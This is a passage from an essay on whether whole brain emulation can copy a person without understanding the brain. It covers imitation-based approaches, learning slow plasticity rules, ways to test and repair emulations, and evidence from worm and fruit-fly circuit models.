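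The commenter calls this distillation, the usual term in machine learning for training one network on the inputs and outputs of another. The idea is that a brain's inputs and outputs indirectly encode the structure that produced them, so a network trained on enough of them will recover some of that structure. The commenter thinks this doesn't strictly require neuroscience, though neuroscience would help to choose the network's design.

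Mitelut (2024) argues in *A theory of neural emulators* that a network trained only to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour could become indistinguishable from the animal, even in its conscious experience. He points out that surgeons can already produce emotions, images and even the desire to act by passing a current through an awake patient's brain, though they can't fully explain how these arise. But the patient's brain already has everything it needs to produce an emotion, whereas an artificial network would have to acquire all of that from the data.

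Mitelut calculates that recording 128 places in the brains of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would produce about as many data points as he thinks GPT-4 had for training. That comparison is too generous because a signal changes little in a thousandth of a second, so most data points would nearly repeat the previous ones. With so few places, each recording would also blend the activity of many neurons.

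*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports rough guesses from about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders that a lo-fi mouse emulation would cost $20 million or more and a lo-fi human emulation $1 billion to $2 billion, compared with $2 billion to $4 billion for a detailed human emulation. They also noted that it would be hard to collect examples of every relevant task and behaviour, so a lo-fi emulation might not cope with unfamiliar situations.

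A more basic problem is that recordings capture only what the brain does during the recording. If Anna doesn't think about her tenth birthday in that time, the data may contain no trace of the memory, even though her synapses still store it. Longer recordings would help, but nobody recalls everything they know, even in two years. Deep brain regions are also hard to record, as are internal signals such as hunger and hormone levels. The network would have to fill the gaps with guesses based on other people or on Anna's other behaviour.

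*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* suggests combining imitation with scanning. Builders would train a neural network for each brain region to predict whatever data exist for that region. They would also train all the networks together to match whole-brain signals, such as electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Whenever scientists managed to simulate a region realistically, builders could replace that region's network with the simulation. The paper also suggests that human brains may be similar enough for builders to scan only the regions that make a person distinctive.

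The proposal acknowledges that existing data are poor. Researchers usually collect only one kind of data from each animal, and for some regions they have almost none from any animal. They would have to fit the networks for those regions mostly to signals from the whole brain. Degeneracy would be worst there, because a huge number of different networks could produce the same faint pattern on the scalp.

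### Why slow changes are the hardest to learn

Most brain models leave out lasting plasticity, so they can't form new long-term memories. To add it, builders need update rules for processes that last from a fraction of a second to weeks.

| Process | Timescale | State of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds to seconds | Well-tested equations, though it's unclear how much detail they need |
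| Brief strengthening or weakening of a synapse | Up to several seconds | Good models exist |
| Lasting changes in synaptic strength | Minutes to hours | Models fit laboratory experiments but may not fit natural activity |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to weeks | Least well understood |

Slower processes are harder partly because they depend on more of the cell's chemistry, including gene activity and the production of new proteins. They are also very hard to observe. Microscopes that can show a synapse in full detail work only on dead tissue, so they can't follow the same synapse over several days. Researchers can observe living neurons in a dish for longer, but those neurons don't receive the signals they would get in an animal.

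Short recordings barely constrain the rules that govern slow changes in the brain. Suppose the synapses in a model grow 1% too strong every hour. An hour-long recording would be too noisy to reveal the error, but after 100 hours the synapses would be about 2.7 times as strong as they should be (1.01^100 ≈ 2.7). Real neurons have mechanisms that stop their synapses from growing out of control, but builders would need the right rules for those too.

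Such mistakes would affect what sort of person the copy became. Drugs, stress and lost sleep change how people learn and feel, partly by acting on the same slow chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might wake up as Anna and then change as if she had taken an unknown drug for months.

Builders could try to learn the rules from a huge number of experiments. Each would show how the state of one type of neuron, given its starting state and inputs, had changed after a set time. A laboratory could grow human neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. This kills the neurons, so each experiment gives only one end point.

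At perhaps $30 to $100 per experiment, plus equipment, the rough costs are:

| Number of experiments | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion |

Nobody knows how many experiments would be enough, because nobody has learned the complete update rules for even one type of neuron. Researchers have used between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements to fit a detailed model of one chemical pathway. A million measurements would cover one pathway in each of 100 to 1,000 types of neuron, which is roughly the number of types in the human brain. But each type has many pathways, which affect one another.

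Computer simulations of the molecules could replace some of the experiments, and they show every step of a process instead of only the end point, but they currently take far too much computing power. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical process in a single dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps that carry synapses, takes about 2,400 hours on one processor core. Simulating an hour of it would take more than 860,000 hours.

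If people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in their update rules, one set of rules learned from data could serve for everyone, with some adjustment for genetic differences. Learning the rules doesn't require knowing what a circuit computes. But as with the taste cell and its eight-hour memory, an experimenter has to vary the right things and wait long enough. Both are much easier if she knows what the cell is for.

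### Does an opaque model count as a copy?

An emulation can succeed even if no one understands how it works, as long as its internal workings match the brain's. Whether they match depends on which parts of the model the builders left to be learned in training.

If researchers know the right equations for a neuron and use machine learning only to find the parameter values, they are still copying. The fitted values are part of their component knowledge. The same is true if they train a small network to replace a neuron's update rule, provided that the network gives the right result in every state the neuron is likely to enter, including states that take days to develop.

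It's different if the builders train a network to replace a whole brain region and judge it by how well the complete model performs. This training rewards any method that works, and most ways of doing a task well aren't Anna's. The replacement might learn quickly and remember well by a method that no human brain uses. The more gaps the builders fill this way, the less of the result is a copy, even if it becomes more capable.

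Learning a brain region's input-output behavior from data could work if the region always turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Supporters of this approach could argue that an emulation only has to match the brain at some suitable level of description, so the insides of such a region don't matter, just as nobody needs to simulate the atoms in a transistor. But most regions that matter to a person's memory and character change over time, so their output depends on years of earlier input. A network replacing one of them would have to start with everything the region has stored and then change as the region would have. Its builders would need a scan to recover what is stored and the slow update rules to reproduce the changes, and they were hoping to do without both.

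A model with trained replacements could therefore pass for Anna at first. It might answer questions as she would and recognise her friends. But it would learn from its experiences in its own way, so by the end of the week it might have memories and habits that Anna would never have formed.

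## How would anyone check an emulation, or repair one that fails?

Randal Koene, who coined the term "whole brain emulation", used to emphasise that builders who knew the brain's mechanisms and scanned enough of them would get a working brain. In a 2021 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth*, he called that view "a bit naïve". It assumes that builders collect the right data, know how to turn the data into parameters and use the right model. He said that all of this needs testing, and that builders need to understand the brain to test it.

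His example was the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. Suppose builders have modelled the hippocampus of a man called Steve. Before they can check whether the model matches Steve's hippocampus, they have to check that it works like a human hippocampus, so they need to know fairly well how human hippocampi work. They don't need to understand everything about Steve, because they can collect the data that make the model specific to him.

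In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene still agreed that builders could do without a total understanding of the brain. But he was already complaining that the Oxford workshop's roadmap had concentrated on structural data and neglected system identification, which means working out how a system turns its inputs into outputs. He proposed dividing a piece of tissue into small parts, modelling each one and checking whether the reassembled parts did what the whole had done. He expected this to be hard to validate if researchers chose the pieces arbitrarily, and suggested starting with the retina, whose function is roughly known, unlike that of a random cube of cortex.

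Koene also uses "understanding" broadly. In the same interview he said biologists increasingly count making a good model of something as understanding it. To check Steve's hippocampus, testers mainly need to know what healthy hippocampi do, and they could learn much of that by recording from many people, without finding out how the hippocampus stores a memory. They would still need some idea of its function to know what to record. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are "place cells", which fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers who recorded these cells without tracking the rat's position would see irregular firing, and might accept a model whose cells fired just as irregularly but in the wrong places.

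### Five kinds of test

Builders could test an emulation in at least five ways. The tests lower in this table are generally harder to pass, but the last two measure only outward behaviour, so builders would need to combine them with tests of the emulation's internal activity.

| Test | What it could miss | What the testers need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical activity: the model has normal firing rates, rhythms and sleep | The model has somebody else's memories, or none | What normal activity looks like |
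| Held-out recordings: the model predicts recordings of the same brain that its builders didn't use | Errors in situations that the recordings don't cover | How to record and score activity |
| Perturbation: the model responds as the brain does when experimenters stimulate neurons, silence them or give a drug | Slow effects, and perturbations nobody tried | How to intervene, and which interventions are worth trying |
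| Behaviour: in a simulated body, the model acts and learns like the original | The right behaviour produced by a different method | What the animal does, including what it does rarely |
| Recognition: people who knew the person accept the copy | A good imitation, or the loss of memories nobody asks about | A lot about the person, but nothing about brains |

Testers can score predictions of held-out recordings without any theory of the brain. In ZAPBench, a benchmark described by Zanichelli and colleagues, a model receives ten seconds of activity from a young zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. Its score is the average size of its errors. But a program could do well on this test by finding statistical patterns, without containing anything that works like a neuron. The digital twins of mouse visual cortex also predict held-out recordings, even though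 their model neurons don't affect one another.

Perturbation tests can reveal faults that passive recordings miss, as in the fitted three-neuron circuit. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, give another example, a system with state x and input u:

rate of change of x = −(ax³ − cx − d) + bu + random noise

You can picture x as the position of a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The input u tilts the landscape, and b determines how far. When u is zero, bu is also zero, so two systems that differ only in b behave the same way. Nobody could tell them apart without disturbing them, however long they watched.

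Suppose a and c are 1 and d is 0, which puts the valleys at −1 and +1. Without noise, a steady input moves the ball out of the left valley only if bu is more than about 0.385. An input of 0.3 leaves the ball there if b is 1, but sends it to the right valley if b is 2. Now suppose the left valley represents waking, the right valley represents sleep, and the input is a drug. A model with the wrong b could match months of drug-free recordings and then switch to the sleep state after a dose that should have had little effect.

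García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical neural networks on 60 systems of this kind, one with inputs and one without. They then adapted both networks to new systems, using two to five measurements per system. The network trained with inputs was better at predicting how the new systems would respond. With more measurements, a model that started from the correct form of the equation did about as well without earlier training. This was a toy simulation with no brain data, and it used exact rates of change that no laboratory could measure.

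Experimenters can run a perturbation test without knowing what a circuit computes. They silence some neurons in an animal, silence the same neurons in the model and compare the results. They couldn't try every combination, but knowing what a circuit is for helps them choose which ones to test. They would have far fewer options with a person, mostly mild ones such as caffeine or a night without sleep.

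Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test" for checking behaviour. A virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a real animal's when it explores new places, meets threats or learns tasks. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as more of a concept than a working benchmark. To design the beaver test, testers would need to know a lot about beavers but not about their brains. A network trained only to imitate beavers could pass, even if its internal workings didn't match those of a beaver's brain.

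An imitation of a person could also fool friends and relatives, but memory can be tested more strictly. Before her scan, Anna could write 20 questions that only she can answer, list ten plausible options for each, and seal the correct answers. Random guessing would get half or more right less than once in 100,000 attempts. An imitation trained on her diary and recordings would have to guess if they contained no trace of the answers, while a good copy of her synapses should do about as well as Anna.

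The testers wouldn't need to know how brains store memories, because they could ask the copy what it remembers. Reading a memory directly from a map of synapses would take much more understanding. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), a newsletter from the Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit that Koene founded, describes a $100,000 prize for the first team to read any non-trivial memory this way. Nobody had won it by the end of 2025.

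### What counts as a match

Testers can't judge an emulation just by running it beside the original brain and seeing whether the two diverge. Brains are noisy and possibly chaotic, so even a good copy could soon behave differently. If a small error doubled every ten milliseconds, it would grow about a millionfold in a fifth of a second.

Testers can instead measure how well a brain predicts itself. They show an animal the same video several times and see how much a neuron's response varies. Let S be the variance of the part of the response that repeats each time, and N the variance of the part that doesn't:

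correlation between two showings = S / (S + N)

highest correlation a model can reach with one showing = √(S / (S + N))

If S and N are equal, two showings have a correlation of 0.5, and even a perfect model reaches only about 0.71, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.57 has reached about 80% of that ceiling.

Testers can calculate a noise ceiling without knowing what the neuron is for, but they have to repeat the same conditions. Nobody can replay an afternoon of Anna's daydreaming, and an animal that has seen a video 50 times may no longer respond as it did the first time. When testers can't repeat the activity, they have to compare statistics, such as how often the brain and the model enter a certain state and how long they stay in it.

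A noise ceiling also counts everything that doesn't repeat as noise, including hidden signals such as the taste cell's eight-hour memory. A model without that memory could therefore get a perfect score.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a test that a model passes if it predicts an animal's brain activity as well as the brain activity of another animal of the same species does. In one region of primate frontal cortex, the best models fall far short of this.

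That would be a sensible standard for a generic emulation, but it's too low for a copy of Anna. A model that matches Anna's brain no better than her neighbour's brain does may be a good model of a human brain, but it isn't a model of hers. Her emulation has to match more closely than any other person's brain would, and should come close to the limit set by the noise in her own brain. In Koene's example, the model must likewise pass first as a human hippocampus and then as Steve's.

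### Benchmarks with a known answer

Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main challenges. They want a set of benchmarks that combines predictions of neural activity, behaviour in a simulated body and responses to perturbation. Cell biologists already have a public contest based on perturbations. Entrants in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) see data from undisturbed cells and must predict how those cells will respond to perturbations, while the organisers keep the measured responses secret.

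Koene's own proposal is the Brain Emulation Challenge. Its organisers point out that no real brain can serve as an answer key, because nobody fully knows how any brain works. They therefore make synthetic brain tissue in software, as Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* explains:

1. The organisers generate virtual neurons and wire them into a circuit with a hidden function.
2. They produce the kind of data a laboratory would get from real tissue, such as electron microscope images and electrode recordings.
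3. Entrants use the data to build a working model.
4. The organisers test whether the model performs the hidden function. They also compare its wiring with the original's and give the entrants a list of the changes that would make the two match.

One practice circuit has seven neurons and fires only when exactly one of its two inputs does. Another stores seven patterns of activity, each standing for a position in a maze. The list of changes is especially useful because it lets entrants see exactly where their copy went wrong, which they couldn't do with a real brain.

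In mid-2024 the Challenge's organisers thought they were a few months from launching it, but in July 2026 Carboncopies Foundation's *Challenge Level 1* still listed the first full data set as "Not Yet Available".

Synthetic tissue can expose a bad method, since one that can't recover seven neurons from artificial data shouldn't be trusted with a mouse brain. But a good score proves less, because the tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers thought of. Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* concedes that some of the designers' assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. A method that omits an undiscovered mechanism could therefore get a perfect score and still fail on a real brain.

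Researchers will eventually have to test their methods on living cells, but Koene recommended starting with simulations, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). One group at the workshop proposed finding the simplest possible set of neurons, uploading it and checking that the copy had kept a memory.

### How oxytocin neurons fire together

When an emulation fails a test, its builders learn that something is wrong, but not what. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes uses the neurons that make mother rats release milk to illustrate how long it can take to find the cause.

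About 9,000 neurons in a rat's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, make the hormone oxytocin. Each normally fires one to three spikes a second, out of sync with the others. When pups suckle, all the neurons burst together every five minutes or so, each firing 50 to 150 spikes in one to three seconds. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the mammary glands release milk about ten seconds later. Wakerley and Lincoln discovered this pattern in anaesthetised rats in the 1970s, as *Beyond lactation* recounts.

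Physiologists therefore knew which cells were involved, what they did and why. They didn't know how the cells fired together, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions seemed to link them. Cells in slices or cultures never quite reproduced the bursts. A tiny amount of oxytocin injected into the hypothalamus made bursts more likely during suckling, and a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented them, so the hormone had to be acting inside the brain as well. Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem, wrote that it took another twenty years to build an explanation.

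The explanation turned on the neurons' dendrites, which in these cells release oxytocin as well as receiving signals. Dendrites from neighbouring cells lie together in bundles of three to eight, so the oxytocin from one cell can excite the others. Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, built a model of this with 48 neurons and 12 bundles. Each neuron has two dendrites, in different bundles, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold that keeps changing:

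threshold = baseline + brief rise after each spike + slower rise after intense firing − effect of nearby oxytocin

The model produces bursts in the following way:

1. Suckling gradually makes the oxytocin stored in the dendrites available for release.
2. When a neuron happens to fire two spikes less than 50 milliseconds apart, its dendrites release some oxytocin.
3. The oxytocin lowers the thresholds of all the neurons in the same bundle, so they fire faster and release more.
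4. If the stores are large enough, this spreads from bundle to bundle until all the neurons are firing rapidly.
5. The burst drains the stores. Other chemicals, called endocannabinoids, also reduce the neurons' inputs, and the cells fall silent for a while.

Rossoni and colleagues tuned their model's parameters to match the timing of spikes in real cells, both during and between bursts, and then left the parameters unchanged. The model's bursts came every 248 seconds on average, close to the interval in real rats.

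The model also reproduced some strange experimental results. Exciting the cells more can stop the bursts, because frequent small releases use up the stored oxytocin, while inhibiting the cells can start the bursts, because the stores have time to build up. The team already knew about these experiments, so the model didn't predict the results blind. Reproducing them is still good evidence for the model, because it did so through the same mechanism that causes the bursts.

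Byrnes argues that what these cells do is easy to describe but very hard to reproduce from the properties of single neurons. Reproducing it took decades, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. Builders who didn't know about the bursts would have a harder time. If they left out the release from dendrites, their simulated cells would still fire one to three spikes a second, as the real cells do almost all the time. The model could pass every test based on recordings from rats that weren't nursing, and the fault would appear only when a simulated mother tried to nurse her pups.

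However, the physiologists lacked component knowledge. They had to find out that dendrites release oxytocin, when they release it and how it affects neighbouring cells. Once Rossoni and colleagues put those facts into a model, the bursts emerged, as the copying argument predicts. A mathematical analysis of the bursting, *Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network*, came out in 2012, four years after the model worked. Still, because the physiologists knew what the cells were for, they could tell that something was missing and where to look for it.

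Someone who knows what the cells do could also repair a faulty model with a shortcut, such as a rule that releases a pulse of oxytocin every five minutes during suckling, without simulating the dendrites. The mother could then feed her pups. But the rule wouldn't reproduce the effects of drugs that excite or inhibit the cells unless whoever wrote it knew about those effects and added them.

### Finding a fault among billions of parts

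Byrnes says that until a simulation matches the brain, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". The three-neuron circuit from earlier shows why. A makes B fire, B makes C fire, and C shuts A off. If all three neurons in a copy fire without stopping, the cause could be that C's effect on A is too weak, A's constant input is too strong or A's threshold is too low. Someone who knew that C was supposed to stop A would probably check that connection first. In a human emulation, the symptom might be that Anna's copy can't sleep, and the fault could be in any of trillions of parts.

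Correcting a real error can make a model worse. In the fitted version of the circuit, two wrong numbers together produced the right rhythm. If the builder corrected only one of them, A's constant input, A would never stop firing, and she might easily conclude that the new measurement was wrong.

Engineers often find faults by comparing a broken machine with a working one, without knowing what each part is for. The same method works on the three neurons. Suppose A, B and C all fire at step 2 in both the original and the copy, but at step 3 A goes silent in the original and keeps firing in the copy. Each neuron's next state depends only on what is acting on it now, so the fault must be in A or in something that acts on A. The builder can work this out without knowing whether the circuit is for swimming or counting.

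Builders could in principle check a whole brain emulation neuron by neuron, giving each simulated neuron the inputs its real counterpart received and comparing their outputs. Each check would start from recorded inputs, so an error in one neuron would not spread to the rest. This is the best answer to Byrnes because it requires recordings instead of a theory of how brains compute.

But a single neuron in a living brain has thousands of inputs, so nobody can record them all. Testing every neuron would also produce many false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged one healthy neuron in a million would flag about 86,000 in a human brain. Builders would then have to decide which apparent faults mattered. Byrnes points out that you can't tell whether a part is accurate enough if you don't know what it's supposed to do.

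Engineers can also swap parts between a broken machine and a working one. If a single part is faulty, they can replace half the parts, see whether the problem goes away, and repeat the test on whichever half contains the fault. For 86 billion neurons, this would take only 37 rounds. The closest equivalent for brains is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which Koene often cites. Berger fits equations that predict the spikes that should leave a piece of tissue from the spikes that enter it, so that a device can replace the tissue. Experimenters can then test whether the brain still works with the device in place. But nobody can swap half a brain this way, and a model of a brain would probably have many faults at once.

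Locating a fault is also only part of repairing it. In the oxytocin case, a comparison with a real rat would have led builders to the right cells at the right moment. Physiologists had got that far in the 1970s, but they took decades more to find the missing mechanism.

Checking and repairing emulations is easier with animals because builders can improve the method and try again with another animal. If copies of 100 mice in a row passed a demanding test, the builders could be fairly confident that the method fails less than 3% of the time. They could then trust the copy of the next mouse without understanding how it works.

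They could not rely on this record for parts of the human brain that mice lack. The scan would also have destroyed Anna's brain, so if her copy couldn't sleep, they could compare it only with recordings made before the scan and with other people's brains. They could score every test in the table without knowing how her brain computes anything. But to find out why the copy couldn't sleep, they would need either many more experiments on other brains or enough knowledge of how brains produce sleep to work out what had gone wrong.

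## What have attempts to emulate worms and flies shown?

Emulation builders who expect to need many attempts usually start with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, each with a name because every worm has nearly the same cells. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, so critics of emulation ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. Computing power can't be the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons.

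An adult fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's nervous system, and researchers finished the first complete map of one only in 2024. Yet models of fly circuits have made more impressive predictions than models of the worm. How strongly this suggests that a brain can be copied without being understood depends on what knowledge researchers built into each model, what the model reproduced, and whether anyone already understood the circuit.

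### Digital worms

In the 2010s, the OpenWorm project made the first serious attempt to emulate a worm, combining its wiring diagram with models of its ion channels and body. The project's overview, *OpenWorm*, describes two main programs. One, c302, builds networks of model neurons, and the other, Sibernetic, simulates the body moving through fluid or gel. The developers hoped biologists would use the simulation for experiments that are difficult in a real worm, such as deleting chosen connections.

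BAAIWorm, a 2024 model by Chinese researchers, lets the simulated surroundings affect the nervous system as the body moves. *From small brains to smart machines*, a review of what AI might learn from the worm, says that models of this kind include the shapes of the neurons, their synaptic connections, the arrangement of the muscle fibres, and how far each contraction moves the body. It suggests that such models can already replace some slow experiments on living worms.

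Schons calls OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable given their small budgets, but says that they reproduce only a limited range of behaviour, often inaccurately. BAAIWorm's synapses are also fixed, so it can't learn, while a real worm can learn to associate a smell with an experience.

A narrower model has done better on a smaller task. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models only a core set of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Left alone, the model settles into a state in which the forward neurons are more active than the reversal neurons. Other researchers had found the same bias towards crawling forwards in the worm's network. Biologists knew what these neurons did before anyone built the model.

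### What the worm's wiring diagram misses

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring predicts one neuron's effect on another. They held 113 awake worms still under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, a laser switched on one neuron for up to half a second while the microscope recorded calcium levels in the other neurons of the head. Calcium rises when a neuron is active. By combining the recordings from all the worms, they got data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

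In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, but in a large fraction of directly connected pairs, one neuron reliably showed no response when the other was stimulated.

Signals can also travel by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues used a computer model to predict responses from the whole wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits. Then they stimulated the model's neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those of real neurons. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the sizes matched so badly that R² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average response.

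Wrong parameters could have caused the poor match, so they used a program to find the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor. If the model's equations are roughly right, no choice of synaptic strengths would have produced a good match, because some of the signals don't travel along the connections in the diagram.

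Many of the missing signals are neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release outside their synapses and that drift to other cells. Stimulating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, although RID has only a few weak outgoing connections and the wiring model predicts no response. These three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some in less than a second. Neuropeptides can also reverse the effect of a connection. One sensory neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour through a synapse, but excites it overall because it also releases a neuropeptide.

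But neuropeptides can't explain the whole mismatch, because the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses poorly, although better than those of normal worms. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. The worms were also unusual, because the genes that made the experiment possible left them crawling at less than a fifth of normal speed. These doubts don't affect the results for RID, which are clear from the recordings.

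Randi and colleagues then built a simulation without using the wiring, relying only on their measurements of how activity in each neuron affects activity in each other neuron. It was better than the wiring model at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm. The researchers didn't need to know what any neuron was for, so this is some evidence that better measurements can make up for missing theory. However, the test was fairly easy, and the simulation did best when the researchers stimulated six of its neurons, which they had chosen because those gave the best match.

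Like the digital twins of mouse visual cortex, this model is a simulation, not an emulation. If neuron A affects neuron C only through neuron B in the animal, silencing B in the model won't stop A from affecting C.

### Could anyone measure a whole worm?

Haspel and colleagues (2023) argue in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that researchers could measure how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs. They would have to stimulate every input, and combinations of inputs, while recording all the outputs. A neuron's response also depends on the worm's internal state, so they would need to repeat this in several states. Since each neuron has a counterpart in every worm, researchers could combine data from many animals and use machine learning to build a model from them.

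"Reverse engineering" usually means working out how something does its job. Haspel and colleagues use the term for something closer to knowing how the parts behave, which they compare to knowing how the currents through a chip's transistors depend on their inputs. Someone could therefore complete their programme without being able to explain how a worm finds food.

The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, stimulating each pair once would take 16 days without a break, and stimulating each group of three would take more than four years. Pooling data from many worms may also be misleading. Randi and colleagues found that the same stimulation could produce a response on one occasion and none on another, and that even the sign of the response could change, so an average over many worms might not describe any of them.

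Recording neural activity is just as hard. Schons reports that the best recordings from freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons, because the head swings by nearly twice its width every second and the body bends into shapes that no current software can follow. He thinks this lack of data is one of the main reasons small brains are still hard to model.

### A fly brain made of identical neurons

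The best evidence for copying comes from the fruit fly. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images of a female fly's brain, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the result, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The finished connectome has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. They gave every neuron the same simple rule. A neuron has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g, which fades within a few milliseconds:

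rate of change of v = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms,  rate of change of g = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron fires, the g of each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them if the first neuron is excitatory, or falls by that amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Given these numbers, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least 162 synapses. Neurons with weaker connections have to fire several times in quick succession, or together with others, to have the same effect.

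The rule leaves out the neurons' shapes, their different receptors, the electrical junctions between neurons, and neuropeptides. Under it, a neuron without input never fires. Shiu and colleagues took almost all the numbers from earlier research on flies. They chose only the 0.275 themselves, setting it so that strongly activating the taste neurons for sugar would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the first segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

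They then used the model to predict results they hadn't fitted it to. In one experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted that it would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 types | 91 types |

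The model was correct for 95% of the 106 types. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 types had any effect, so always answering "no" would have been correct for 87%. The model predicted that 11 types would have an effect and was right about ten of them, which is much harder to do.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% excluding the 106 types above. The model's results depended on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real wiring.

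Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which respond to low levels of salt, would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from trying to eat very sweet food. Biologists had thought these neurons helped attract flies to salt, but experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions. Shiu and colleagues also tried the model, without refitting it, on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. It predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would not strongly activate a key neuron in that circuit, despite having 78 synapses onto it, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

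In these cases the copy gave the right answer before anyone knew why, as expected if the copying argument is right. Shiu and colleagues later looked for the reason and found that, in the model, three inhibitory neurons block the signal from the touch-sensitive group. Nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

Flies need a neuron called Usnea to start feeding, but silencing it in the model made no difference. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced, so the model is probably missing a neuropeptide, as was often the case in the worm. The model also missed the effect of another neuron, Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. Resting neurons never fire in the model, so Phantom has no activity to suppress.

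The fly model's results depended on an assumption about glutamate, a neurotransmitter that can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they instead assumed that it excites, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, and its false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

Building the model took some theory, though far less than a critic might expect. Shiu and colleagues already knew which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, and they picked two of the best-studied circuits in the fly. Even strong sugar signals made only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons fire. Schons points out that the virtual fly doesn't fly, sing, socialise or learn.

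*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis of the same wiring, may help explain why such a simple model works. It found that the fly brain's activity is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another. If so, a model can get feeding and grooming right while most of the brain is silent or wrong, so its success with those two circuits doesn't tell us much about the others. The analysis assumes that signals simply add up, and says experimenters still need to stimulate neurons across the brain to measure how far signals actually spread.

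### Telling the model what the circuit is for

Synapse counts alone didn't work as well for vision. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type are identical and that the wiring repeats across the eye. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

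Lappalainen and colleagues had no recordings to fit these numbers to, so they trained the network on film clips to work out which way things were moving in each part of the picture. They repeated the training to produce fifty different models, then compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies.

For 32 types of neuron, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5. They detected motion in much the same way as real flies do, with fast excitation from one point in the picture and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point, although nobody had programmed this method into them.

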